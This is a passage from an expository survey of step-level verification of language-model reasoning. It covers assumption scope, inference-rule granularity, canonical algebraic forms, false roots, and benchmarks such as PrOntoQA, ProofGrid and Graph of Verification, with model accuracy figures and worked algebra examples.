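| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x² = 9 | none (given) |
| 2 | x ≥ 0 | none (assumption) |
| 3 | x = 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | x + 1 = 4 | 3 |

The graph has no cycles, lines 3 and 4 follow from their premises, and every line except the answer is used in a later step. But x could also be −3, which would make x + 1 equal to −2. The model handled only one of the two cases, so its answer still depends on line 2.

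The appendix describes what happens when a proof closes an assumption properly, but the format can't record whether it did. The rule for proof by contradiction needs a whole derivation as its input, while operations in Definition A.1 take only individual results. The paper's model of how solutions are written also allows a new line as soon as all its parents are present, and parents never become unavailable. For example, a proof that there is no largest whole number might assume that N is the largest, show that N + 1 is larger, and conclude that no such N exists. A later step could still cite "N is the largest whole number" as an established fact.

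Another problem is that proof by cases can create a cycle if each node represents a canonical result. For example, we can prove |x| = 3 from x² = 9 by considering x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. The result |x| = 3 appears at the end of each case and again as the overall conclusion. If all three were the same node, the conclusion would be its own premise. The appendix avoids this by treating each occurrence as a separate node, but to tell them apart, a checker needs a record of which assumption each one depends on.

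### Scope in NDL

An assumption's scope is the part of a proof in which it is in force. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that simple rules for passing from some sentences to another have no notion of scope. It uses a small formal language, NDL, which marks scope with braces. (NDL is a language for natural deduction, a style of formal proof that opens and closes assumptions much as mathematicians do.)

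As the checker reads an NDL proof, it keeps an *assumption base*, the set of statements currently available. The proof can contain three kinds of construction:

- A rule application derives a result if the statements the rule requires are in the base.
- An "assume p" block adds p to the base while the checker reads the block. If the block ends in q, the result is "if p then q". The checker then removes p and everything derived inside the block.
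- A sequence of proofs adds the result of each one to the base for the next.

NDL handles only statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", but the same idea works for algebra. In the four-line proof, lines 3 and 4 would be inside an "assume x ≥ 0" block. The only result available outside the block would be "if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 = 4", so the checker would reject x + 1 = 4 as the answer. The checker would accept the proof that |x| = 3, because its two blocks establish "if x ≥ 0, then |x| = 3" and "if x < 0, then |x| = 3", and the rule for cases combines these with the fact that one of the two assumptions must hold.

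The paper states a theorem that any conclusion an NDL proof derives from a base really follows from that base. The theorem depends on the "if p" in the result of an assume block, where p is the assumption. A summary of the definition in the paper omits the "if p", apparently by mistake, and a checker built from that summary would accept the four-line proof.

The paper's benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts or fill gaps. The simplest writing task has 400 problems, most with at most three basic statements. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a fully correct NDL proof for 93% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 60% and GPT-4o for 10%. The scores rose to 99%, 94% and 15% with a more tolerant checker, which allowed syntax errors and small slips, such as taking the left half of an "and" instead of the right. Many failures were therefore problems with notation,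 at least for the stronger models.

The tolerant checker still rejects the use of a statement outside the assumption base, an error that the paper classes among the "most properly logical errors". GPT-5 made this error while trying to prove "A and C". It assumed "not C" for one case and then asserted A, although A was not a premise, an open assumption or an earlier result.

In a checking task with 300 proofs, half of them correct, models had to find and classify the first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 94% and GPT-4o on 23%. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof that used the rule from A to "B or A", where B can be any statement. It mistook B, an argument of the rule, for a premise. In its error report, it wrote that the proof had not established B, and then that there was no error. Even the strongest models struggled on a harder version, with proofs hundreds of lines long and more deeply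 nested assumptions.

Models also often wrote inferences that they rejected when given them in isolation. This gives some independent support to PARC's approach of checking steps apart from the rest of a solution.

NDL cannot determine where an assumption in ordinary prose ends. A writer might say "Suppose that p holds", draw some conclusions and continue with "Next, consider q". The paper notes that whether p is still assumed at that point may depend on something as slight as a paragraph break. Anyone who translates a chain of thought into NDL has to decide where to put the closing brace, and a wrong choice could hide a leak or create one.

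### Carrying assumptions with each line

A flat list can also keep track of assumptions if each line carries the set of assumptions it depends on. Let A(i) be that set for line i. It takes only a few rules to work it out:

- If line i is a given, A(i) is empty. If it is a temporary assumption, A(i) = {i}.
- An ordinary step inherits the assumptions of all its premises, so A(i) = A(p₁) ∪ … ∪ A(pₙ).
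- If line k is a contradiction, a step may reject an assumption h in A(k). The new line states "not h" and depends on A(k) without h.
- In a proof by cases, each case loses its own assumption, and the conclusion depends on whatever remains, together with the assumptions behind the claim that the cases cover every possibility.

The final answer's set of assumptions must be empty. In the four-line proof, the sets are ∅, {2}, {2} and {2}, so a checker would reject the answer and could identify the assumption responsible. Logicians call a statement with its assumptions attached a sequent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* accepts that sequents can represent this reasoning, but objects that they lose the nested structure of human proofs. With sequents, however, nobody has to rearrange the lines of an existing chain of thought into blocks.

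Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, record assumptions for a different reason, namely that the model has not proved them yet. They asked five models to prove that pairs of programs behave the same. A proof consists of claims that if one relation holds between the two programs' variables before a pair of matching fragments runs, another holds afterwards. The model can leave a claim unproved as an explicit assumption, so a checker can test the proof's overall structure before anyone fills in the details.

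These assumptions can't be closed like x ≥ 0, because the final result is not meant to be an "if" statement. The result remains conditional until someone proves them or a solver confirms them. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 first proved only that two programs started in matching states. It left their main loops, about 80% of the statements, as a single assumption, and proved the rest over two more rounds.

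Stating exactly where a claim holds also exposed an error in the prose version of that argument. Opus had written that x and y had the same values in both programs at the start of every pass through the main loop. But one program reset them at the end of a pass and the other at the beginning of the next, so between passes (x, y) could be (0, 0) in one and (5, 0) in the other. The formal proof needed a relation with separate cases for before the first pass, between passes and after the last.

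Across 200 pairs of programs, the checker accepted 56.4% of proofs without feedback and 80% when models could revise them using its feedback. The assumptions listed in each accepted proof show how much of it the model worked out itself. On 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna produced accepted proofs, Sol's assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements and Luna's covered 76.6%, so Luna left most of the argument to a solver.

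A proof can be wrong even when all its assumptions are confirmed, because the model may make a false inference between claims. Wang and colleagues found such an inference in 14.3% of Luna's first attempts in which the solver had confirmed every assumption.

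## Inference rules and the size of a step

Under Definition A.1, a step is atomic if it applies one primitive operation to its premises. Whether a step is atomic therefore depends on the list of primitive operations, and the same inference can be one step under one list and three under another.

Suppose a problem states that Fae and Max are cats and that every cat is a carnivore, and a model concludes that Fae is a carnivore. Natural deduction has separate rules for "and", "every" and "if", so it needs three steps after the givens:

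| Line | Statement | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fae is a cat and Max is a cat | given |
| 2 | every cat is a carnivore | given |
| 3 | Fae is a cat | from 1, by taking one part of the "and" |
| 4 | if Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore | from 2, by applying it to Fae |
| 5 | Fae is a carnivore | from 3 and 4, by modus ponens |

Another system might have a single rule that leads from "a is an F" and "every F is a G" to "a is a G". This rule combines the inferences on lines 4 and 5, so the derivation shrinks to two steps. If the rule also accepts a list of Fs, the conclusion follows from lines 1 and 2 in one step. These larger rules only abbreviate smaller steps, so they don't prove anything new, but they change how we describe a model that writes line 5 straight after the givens. Under the largest rule, the model has taken one atomic step from lines 1 and 2, whereas in natural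 deduction it has left out lines 3 and 4, which are the premises of line 5.

### PrOntoQA

Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) was the first paper to apply these distinctions systematically to language models. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, has only two rules. One lets a proof restate a sentence from the question. The other, which they call a hop, lets a proof conclude "a is a G" from "a is an F" and "every F is a G".

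A program generates a small synthetic world, made up of a chain of 3 to 10 categories and some of their properties. It then generates a proof with one, three or five hops and translates both into simple English. In one version the categories have invented names such as "wumpus", so a model can't answer from facts in its training data. The prompt contains eight worked examples followed by a new true-or-false question. Because the English comes from a simple grammar, a program can parse each sentence of the model's reasoning back into logic and try to prove it from earlier sentences.

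The table shows how the program would label four possible steps if the question's premises were that Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore and every carnivore is a mammal.

| Step | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fae is a carnivore | strictly valid, atomic | takes one hop |
| Fae is a mammal, written straight after "Fae is a cat" | strictly valid, non-atomic | takes two hops and skips "Fae is a carnivore" |
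| Every cat is a mammal | broadly valid | needs a rule for chaining general statements, which is not on the list |
| Every carnivore is a cat | invalid | does not follow |

The program also labels a step "misleading" if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not. For example, if the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" may be true but not help the proof. Saparov and He count every broadly valid step as non-atomic, but this depends on the rules they chose. If their list included the chaining rule, "every cat is a mammal" would be atomic.

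Their main results are for text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT and the only model they tested that did better than chance. On five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off.) But the model found a valid proof only 54.5% of the time when the question listed the general statements in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

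The model's main weakness was planning. In failed proofs, the first departure from the reference proof was usually a misleading step, not an invalid one. In one problem, the model correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus", and the question said that dumpuses are not hot, which was enough to answer it. The model instead used another statement from the question, that dumpuses are vumpuses. It later relied on a statement that the question did not contain, and its answer was wrong. In general, the longer the model had strayed from the reference proof, the less likely it was to return. Worked examples that showed how to back out of a wrong path made no significant difference.

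Saparov and He also compared several ways of scoring a whole proof. Scores that required every step to be atomic agreed poorly with the share of correct answers, and scores that allowed skipped steps agreed better. They conclude that the strict scores underestimate the model. But agreement with the answers is a weak standard, because a model can get half of all true-or-false answers right by guessing.

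These models are now very old, and later tests found different weaknesses. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) first used an existing benchmark in which models must find a path between two points in a network. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96%, but few of the problems required looking more than about two links ahead. On new problems that could require looking hundreds of links ahead, accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain complexity. The same happened on long chains without branches, which required no planning.

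In 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reported almost the reverse of the 2022 finding that models take valid steps but plan poorly. The best models often had a good strategy for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out formally, so the 2022 finding describes one generation of models. These newer models still failed most of the hardest tasks, some of which require keeping track of many combinations at once.

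### Steps outside the list

PrOntoQA needs only two rules because a program generated its questions. Dziri and colleagues' arithmetic primitives are enough for long multiplication because the algorithm is known in advance. Ordinary solutions contain inferences that no short list of rules covers. The designer of a rule set has to decide how a checker should treat these inferences, since rejecting them would throw out good reasoning and ignoring them would let errors through.

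Another option is to include a catch-all rule. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has three specific logical rules and an unstructured one, called "Direct Deduction", for everything else. The catch-all can represent any inference, but it doesn't specify how the conclusion follows, so a checker can't test whether the step applies the rule correctly. It can only test whether the premises entail the conclusion, which for prose usually means asking a language model.

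A catch-all rule also removes the limit on the size of a step. A solution could then consist of the question, the correct answer and one direct deduction. Every valid step would count as atomic, so the term would no longer distinguish small steps from large ones. Errors also become harder to classify. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is not on a list of arithmetic rules, but treated as a direct deduction, it is only the claim that 16/64 equals 1/4. This claim is true, so even a perfect entailment check would accept it.

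A catch-all may still be better than forcing every inference into a rule that doesn't fit. Researchers can make its drawbacks easier to judge by reporting how many steps use it, since a catch-all is a much smaller problem when it covers one step in twenty than when it covers nineteen.

### Learning rules from examples

Researchers usually write the rule set by hand. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) instead try to learn one from models' reasoning about family relationships. They call an inferred step sound relative to a rule set R if its conclusion follows from the premises it cites under some rule in R. A whole trace is sound if all its inferred steps are.

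This is closer to what logicians call validity, because the premises may be false. Chen and Ma describe soundness as necessary but not sufficient for a correct final answer. It is not sufficient because the model may have misread the story, but it isn't strictly necessary either, because two errors can cancel, as in the calculation of Ana's change.

Their rules form a table that gives the result of combining two relationships. For instance, a father's sister is an aunt. They fill in the table using inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of logical statements H that, together with background knowledge B, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The program they use, Popper, generates a candidate for H, tests it, and uses each failure to rule out other candidates.

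The examples come from models' solutions to short stories in CLUTRR, a benchmark on family relationships. A combination is a positive example if the solution's answer is correct and a negative one if it is wrong. These labels would be unreliable for long solutions, where one bad step among many good ones may lead to a wrong answer. Chen and Ma reduce this problem by using stories with only two links, which need just one combination.

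Each rule the program learns is one entry in the table, so it can't discover a general pattern such as "the child of a sibling is a niece or nephew". Chen and Ma also checked the learned table against the correct one and added any missing entries. Their tests therefore measure how useful a good table is, but not whether a model's own reasoning is enough to produce one. The table also allows at most one result for each pair of relationships, so it can't represent that a grandfather's son may be one's father or uncle.

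The checker looks up each combination in a new solution, corrects any wrong result and has the model rewrite what follows. It skips combinations that are not in the table, so a "fully verified" solution may contain unchecked steps. On stories with 8 to 10 links, the checker raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.9% to 75.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.9% to 71.4%.

The errors it found show why the size of a step matters. Wrong combinations made up 43% to 49% of the small models' errors, but only 16% of GPT-5.4's and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For both of these stronger models, at least three quarters of the errors were failures to reverse a relationship. For example, a story may say that Mildred is Gerald's daughter when the chain needs the fact that Gerald is Mildred's father. Reversing a relationship is an inference, but it has no entry in the table and does not count as a separate step,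 so most of the stronger models' errors happened outside the steps that this rule set counts.

### Fine and coarse steps

Researchers also choose the size of a step to suit their purpose. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, wanted to shorten chains of thought by removing unnecessary checking. They had a language model turn each chain into a graph, and instructed it not to treat substitution, expansion, simplification or calculation as a node by itself. Each node had to contain something more substantial, such as a new constraint, an intermediate goal or a conclusion that later reasoning uses. The chains averaged 6,468 tokens and 27.8 nodes, of which 16.8 reviewed earlier work. Human reviewers judged about 85% of the nodes in a sample to be "atomic", meaning that each was a single self-contained piece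 of reasoning.

DAG-Math, by contrast, gives a rearranged equation its own node, as when a solution goes from 2 log(x − 1) = log k to (x − 1)² = k. In the cycling problem, three of the thirteen steps only simplify an earlier expression, so Yuan and colleagues' instructions would not allow them as nodes. Leaving out the algebra makes sense for finding repeated checks, but it is less suitable for finding errors, because the graph would not show where inside a node an algebra mistake occurred.

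The number of steps in a solution is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 averaged 17.8 steps on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 32.8. They suggest that Gemini explored more, but it may also have divided the same reasoning more finely. They also found that the graphs had much the same structure when a different model extracted them, which suggests that different models apply the same instructions fairly consistently. That consistency doesn't make their counts comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues.

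Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, make the step size adjustable. Their checker can check one node at a time or a block of consecutive nodes, such as a paragraph. The premises of a block are all the nodes outside it that are parents of nodes inside it. If the block is the whole solution, the method becomes an ordinary check of everything at once.

They first tested single steps on sums arranged in a triangle. Each row after the first contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, and the last row has one number. About half the triangles had a wrong digit in one sum. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's scores, which combine its accuracy on correct triangles with its accuracy in locating the first error in the others.

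| Additions in the triangle | Checking everything at once | Checking each addition separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

Small steps clearly helped here, but the task suits them unusually well. The checker processes only one equation at a time, so it would miss a number copied wrongly from the row above. The test included no such errors.

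For ordinary solutions, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a block and gave the checker all the earlier paragraphs too. In one problem, Mario buys snowshoes in pairs for six dogs with four legs each. The solution counted a pair for each leg, which doubled the cost. The model accepted this when it checked the whole solution at once, but found the error when it checked that paragraph separately. On MATH problems, checking by paragraph raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 60.7 to 75.2.

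Fang and colleagues argue that paragraphs suit prose better than atomic steps, because dividing prose into atomic steps is unreliable. This is plausible, but they don't check the same solutions both by paragraph and by atomic step. They show that PARC scored lower, at 66.5, but PARC also gives the checker less of the earlier text, which could explain the difference. Smaller units also cost more to check. Compared with checking everything at once, checking each addition in the triangles cost over nine times as much, and checking GSM8K solutions by paragraph cost between three and four times as much.

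### Reliability over a whole solution

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the model writes the same solution in 5 larger steps that are each 95% reliable, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The smaller steps give a more reliable solution in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Each large step replaces four small ones, which are all correct about 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴). Large steps that were 97% reliable would do better, giving about 86% for the whole solution. Smaller steps help only if a model does four things more reliably when it writes them out separately.

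Independence means that an error in one step makes errors in other steps neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Saparov and He's model was less likely to recover the longer it had strayed, and almost half of the faulty steps in PARC's data were wrong only because of an earlier mistake. For a given error rate, clustering raises the share of solutions that are entirely correct. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, solutions contain 0.2 errors on average. If each flawed solution has exactly one error, 80% of solutions are entirely correct. If each flawed solution has four errors, 95% are. The figure of 82%, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the lowest possible value for that error rate.

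Chen and Ma's results allow a rough comparison with real models. A story with n links needs n − 1 combinations. GPT-5.4 was right 89.2% of the time on stories with 2 or 3 links. If each combination had the same independent chance of error, it would be right about 54% of the time on stories with 8 to 10 links, but it was right 59.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be right about 47% of the time on these longer stories, but it was right 56.9% of the time. Clustered errors could explain why both models did better than predicted, but so could errors that cancelled out or lucky answers.

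The calculation also assumes that a step is equally reliable in short and long problems. The abrupt drop that Rameshkumar and colleagues found suggests otherwise, since a fixed error rate would produce a gradual decline.

A checker's errors also compound across steps. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently, it will reject about 18% of correct 20-step solutions, so finer steps give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Fang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH problems show a trade-off between finding errors and accepting correct solutions. Checking by paragraph instead of all at once raised the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error from 38.4% to 65.1%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 93.1% to 79.3%.

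## Algebraic manipulation as a sequence of operations

Arithmetic is the easiest kind of reasoning to write as atomic steps, because each operation takes numbers and returns a number. In *MathQA*, Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) wrote solutions this way for about 37,000 multiple-choice word problems, three years before chain-of-thought prompting. Each solution is a program built from a list of 58 possible operations, and the average program has about five operations.

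### Operation programs

One of the problems concerns a debt due in three years, at 10% simple interest a year. It gives the "banker's gain" as 36 rupees and asks for the debt's present worth. In effect, 36 is three years' interest on some amount, and that amount is three years' interest on the answer. *Calc math qa*, a copy of the dataset, gives this program:

| Reference | Operation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
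| #0 | 36 × 100 | 3,600 |
| #1 | 3 × 10 | 30 |
| #2 | #0 ÷ #1 | 120 |
| #3 | #2 × 100 | 12,000 |
| #4 | #3 ÷ #1 | 400 |

Like the repaired atomic step, this format refers to earlier results by number and in order. In the original paper, the argument is the earlier value itself. That is easier to read, but if two operations both returned 30, a reader couldn't tell which one a later operation used.

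Paid annotators wrote the programs on a platform that let them choose arguments only from the numbers in the question, a list of constants and earlier results. The platform did the arithmetic and accepted a program if it used some numbers from the question and ended very close to the right answer. Because a wrong program can pass that test by luck, at least two of three reviewers also had to approve it. Amini and colleagues had first tried to generate programs automatically from the numbers in existing written solutions, but only 61% passed human review, mainly because the solutions left out numbers and operations.

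The programs leave out the algebra. The written solution to the debt problem sets up and solves the equation 120 = (PW × 3 × 10)/100, where PW is the present worth, but the program contains only the resulting calculation, 120 × 100 ÷ 30. Every value in a program is a number, so a program cannot represent an equation with an unknown or the steps the annotator took to solve it.

### Three steps or one

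For algebra, the operations have to act on expressions and equations. Zhang and colleagues illustrate Definition A.1 by expanding (x + y)²:

| Step | Operation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | expand the square | (x + y)(x + y) |
| 2 | distributive law | x² + xy + yx + y² |
| 3 | commutativity and combining like terms | x² + 2xy + y² |

The definition allows one operation per step, but step 3 uses two. Commutativity turns yx into xy, and combining like terms turns xy + xy into 2xy. Commutativity is redundant here because the canonical map already ignores the order of factors.

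Zhang and colleagues suggest thinking of canonical forms as SymPy objects. Taken literally, this removes step 3, because SymPy collects terms automatically. It also removes step 1, because the product (a + b)(a + b) becomes (a + b)² as soon as a user builds it, according to SymPy's *How It Works*, which documents early versions of the library. Later sources describe the same behaviour, with x + x becoming 2x in SymPy's *Advanced Expression Manipulation* and x · x becoming x² in *What happens, at a high level, when you factor this expression?*, a thread on SymPy's mailing list. Only the distributive law remains, and it leads directly from (x + y)² to x² + 2xy + y².

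Other canonical forms give other counts:

| Differences the canonical form ignores | Steps in the expansion |
| --- | --- |
| wording and spacing | 4 (square, distribute, swap yx, combine) |
| also the order of terms and factors, as in DAG-Math | 3 (square, distribute, combine) |
| also whether repeated terms and factors are merged, as in SymPy | 1 (distribute) |
| also whether brackets are expanded | 0 |

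The last row is plausible. SymPy's *Glossary* gives a common canonical form for fractions of polynomials, in which the numerator and denominator are fully expanded and have no common factor. In that form, (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are both written as x² + 2xy + y².

The canonical form thus determines which manipulations count as reasoning and which mistakes a checker can find. For matrices, AB and BA usually differ, so (A + B)² equals A² + AB + BA + B². A model that writes A² + 2AB + B² has used commutativity where it doesn't hold, but a checker whose canonical form ignores the order of factors would accept the result. SymPy lets users declare symbols noncommutative, and it then preserves their order.

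The *Glossary* discourages excessive automatic simplification because it makes the unsimplified form impossible to represent without special options. A user can tell SymPy to keep x + x as it is, but adding another x then gives 3x. A checker that relied on this option could therefore lose a step several lines after appearing to preserve it.

"Simplify" is a poor name for a primitive operation because Definition A.1 requires an operation with one definite result. The *SymPy* paper notes that simplification has no rigorous mathematical definition, and the library's general-purpose simplification function tries several routines and uses heuristics to pick a result. Narrower operations come closer to meeting the requirement. For example, SymPy's factoring function is guaranteed to split a polynomial with rational coefficients into factors that can't be split further.

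### Rewriting expressions and deriving equations

The expansion of (x + y)² rewrites an expression. Each line equals the previous one for all values of x and y. Solving an equation is different, because each line is a claim that holds only for some values. Let S(E) be the set of values that make an equation E true. A step from E to E′ is:

- valid if S(E) ⊆ S(E′), so that every solution of E also solves E′;
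- reversible if S(E) = S(E′), so that the two equations have exactly the same solutions.

Adding 3 to both sides of an equation is reversible. Squaring both sides is valid but may not be reversible. For example, x = 3 implies x² = 9, but −3 also solves the second equation.

A sequence of valid steps preserves every solution of the original equation but can introduce false ones. If it ends in "x = 3 or x = −3", there are no other solutions, but either candidate may be false. Confirming them usually requires substituting each into the original equation. An entailment check is therefore right to accept squaring both sides. The error occurs later, if the model treats every candidate as a solution without checking.

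An equation can also be solved by rewriting. *Proofs by calculation*, a textbook chapter that teaches proofs both on paper and in Lean, takes the equation 2x + 3 = x. The usual method subtracts x from both sides to get x + 3 = 0, and then concludes x = −3. The chapter's alternative is a single chain of expressions:

x = (2x + 3) − x − 3 = x − x − 3 = −3

The first and third equalities are identities, which hold for every x and need no premises. The second replaces 2x + 3 by x, so its premise is the given equation. This makes the chain easy to check, but someone first has to think of writing x in such an odd way. The chapter calls this "creating" one side of a given equation, and in a system of equations it replaces the instruction to add equation (1) to equation (2).

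Both methods show only that x must be −3 if the equation holds. Substituting −3 for x makes both sides equal to −3, which confirms that −3 is a solution.

### A false root in the logarithm problem

Zhang and colleagues' main example asks for how many integers k from −300 to 300 the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution x. Written as a derivation, their solution has nine lines:

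| Line | Result | Premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 log(x − 1) = log k | none (given) |
| 2 | k is an integer from −300 to 300 | none (given) |
| 3 | the equation must have exactly one real solution | none (given) |
| 4 | x > 1 | 1 |
| 5 | k > 0 | 1 |
| 6 | (x − 1)² = k | 1 |
| 7 | x = 1 + √k or x = 1 − √k | 5, 6 |
| 8 | 1 + √k is the only solution | 4, 5, 7 |
| 9 | there are 300 such values of k | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

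Lines 4 and 5 hold because only positive numbers have real logarithms. Line 6 combines two steps. It applies the law 2 log(x − 1) = log((x − 1)²), then removes the logarithms because equal logarithms have equal arguments. The first of these steps introduces the false root, because 2 log(x − 1) is defined only when x is greater than 1, while log((x − 1)²) is defined for every x except 1. The new equation can therefore have solutions below 1, which can't solve the original.

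If k = 4, line 7 gives x = 3 or x = −1. The value 3 works because 2 log 2 = log 4, but −1 does not because log(−2) is not a real number.

Line 8 rules out 1 − √k because it is less than 1, which contradicts line 4. Zhang and colleagues cite k > 0 to show that √k is positive. Keeping the other candidate also depends on this, since 1 + √k is greater than 1 only if √k is positive. Line 8 would not follow from line 7 alone.

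They also give a wrong solution that goes from the givens to lines 6 and 7 without mentioning that x > 1 or k > 0, concludes that every k gives two solutions, and answers 0. It also overlooks that the equation (x − 1)² = k has one real solution when k = 0 and none when k is negative, so even someone who forgot about the logarithms should have answered 1.

The correct solution also has a gap. Lines 4, 5 and 7 describe what any solution must look like, so they prove that there is at most one solution, but line 9 requires exactly one. No line states that 1 + √k solves the equation, which it does because 2 log √k = log k. A strict entailment check should therefore reject line 8.

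Checking that a candidate lies in the right range does not always show that it is a solution. Squaring √x = −1 gives x = 1, which satisfies x ≥ 0, but √1 is 1, not −1. In the logarithm problem the range check is enough because line 6 is reversible when x > 1. A solution could state that the line is reversible or add a line that substitutes the candidate into the original equation.

### Dividing by zero

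Division can cause the opposite error. Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. This step is invalid, whereas squaring is valid but can add candidate solutions. In the repaired form of the atomic step, dividing by x requires the premise x ≠ 0, which does not follow from the problem.

A model could assume x ≠ 0, derive x = 3, and treat x = 0 as a separate case. It could also avoid dividing, and the side condition that dividing requires, by rewriting the equation in the equivalent form x(x − 3) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so x = 0 or x = 3.

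*Proofs by calculation* has a less obvious example. Given integers with ad = bc and cf = de, it asks for a proof that d(af − be) = 0. A student might start by solving for a = bc/d and f = de/c, but would then have to deal separately with d = 0 and c = 0. The chapter uses substitution instead:

d(af − be) = (ad)f − dbe = (bc)f − dbe = b(cf) − dbe = b(de) − dbe = 0

Nothing in this chain divides, so it works for all integers that satisfy the two given equations.

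A canonical form can also hide a missing side condition. SymPy's *Automatic Simplification* reports that versions up to 0.6.5 always rewrote √(xy) as √x · √y. If x and y are both −1, the first expression is √1 = 1, but the second is i · i = −1, where i is the square root of −1. Later versions apply this rule only if the user has declared both symbols nonnegative.

The *Glossary* now states that SymPy functions perform an operation only if it is true for all values that the assumptions allow. Cancellation is an exception, because SymPy immediately reduces x · (1/x) to 1 even though the product is undefined at x = 0. A user who wants to keep the product unevaluated has to wrap 1/x in a special object. If a checker put each line into SymPy's canonical form before examining it, it would lose the division and any sign that the model should have ruled out zero.

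### Three ways to justify a line

Suppose a model writes (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² as a single line. We can justify this line by deriving it from named laws, one at a time. Using only the basic laws of arithmetic, we need eleven steps: one to write the square as a product, three uses of the distributive law, one of commutativity, three to move brackets in sums, one to combine xy + xy, and two to write xx and yy as squares. A checker only has to confirm that each line fits the pattern of the law it names, so very little can go wrong in the checking. The steps also show which laws the result depends on. For matrices, the derivation fails at the line that uses commutativity.

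Another way is to call a decision procedure, a program that always settles questions of a certain kind. Lean has one called `ring`, which proves equations that follow from the laws of addition, subtraction and multiplication. *Proofs by calculation* uses it in a three-line proof that (a + b)² = 20, given a − b = 4 and ab = 1:

| Line | Justification |
| --- | --- |
| (a + b)² = (a − b)² + 4ab | `ring` |
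| = 4² + 4 · 1 | substitute a − b = 4 and ab = 1 |
| = 20 | `ring` |

The substitution line has to name the equations it uses, and Lean reports an error if the writer names the wrong ones. The `ring` lines have no premises because they are true for all values of a and b. Substitution also distinguishes (xy)z from x(yz), so the expression to be replaced has to be bracketed the right way, while `ring` treats the two as equal.

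A call to `ring` takes one line however much algebra it covers. The chapter's largest example is a version of Brahmagupta's identity:

(2an + bm)² = 2(am + bn)² + (m² − 2n²)(b² − 2a²)

Lean can check this in one line, although the chapter includes two intermediate expressions for human readers. When the procedure fails, the user learns that it could not prove the line, but not which term is wrong. The procedure also covers only a limited kind of algebra, and can't decide whether 1 − √k is an admissible solution of the logarithm problem.

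Testing the line with numbers is the method that needs the least computation. A single disagreement proves that a supposed identity is false, but agreement is only evidence that it is true. For polynomials, we can measure the strength of that evidence. If the two sides are different polynomials whose difference has degree d, and each variable is chosen at random from N numbers, the sides agree with probability at most d/N. For example, the two sides of the false identity (x + y)² = x² + y² differ by 2xy, which has degree 2 and is zero only if x or y is zero. With whole numbers from 0 to 999, the chance of missing the error is just under 0.2% in one test and less than one in 100 million in three independent tests.

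For other functions, the choice of numbers matters more. The equation √(x²) = x holds for every positive number but fails for −1. Testing a step between two equations is harder still, because the test values have to solve the first equation. In the logarithm problem, x = 3 and k = 4 solve both line 1 and line 6, as they should. Testing in the other direction reveals the false root, because x = −1 and k = 4 solve line 6 but not line 1.

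| Method | What success guarantees | Length for (x + y)² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| named laws | the line follows from the laws listed | eleven steps |
| decision procedure | the line follows from the laws the procedure covers | one call |
| numerical testing | the two sides agree at the values tried | a list of test values, with no derivation |

Long derivations from basic laws are also hard to find, since many laws apply at every point and most don't help reach the solution. Poesia and Goodman studied this problem in *Peano* (2022), a theorem-proving environment in which the number of valid next steps is always finite. They used it to express problems and axioms from five sections of Khan Academy's introductory algebra course. Existing reinforcement learning methods could not solve the harder problems. The system solved all the problems once it could also extract reusable sequences of steps,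 called tactics, from its own solutions.

The tactics also put the problems in an order, although the system had met them at random during training. This order agreed significantly with the one Khan Academy's teachers designed, and new systems trained in it learned faster. A tactic stands for several applications of the axioms, but the system uses it as a single step, so the steps grew larger as the system learned.

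## Named lemmas

A tactic in Peano packages a series of moves, whereas mathematicians more often package a result by proving a general statement once, naming it and using it wherever it applies. They usually call it a lemma if it is mainly a step towards another result and a theorem if it matters for its own sake. "Named lemma" here means either, since they work the same way in a derivation.

### Applying a lemma

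Most lemmas have the form "for all x₁, …, xₖ, if H₁, …, Hₘ, then C", where the Hs are the hypotheses. Applying one is a single step with three parts:

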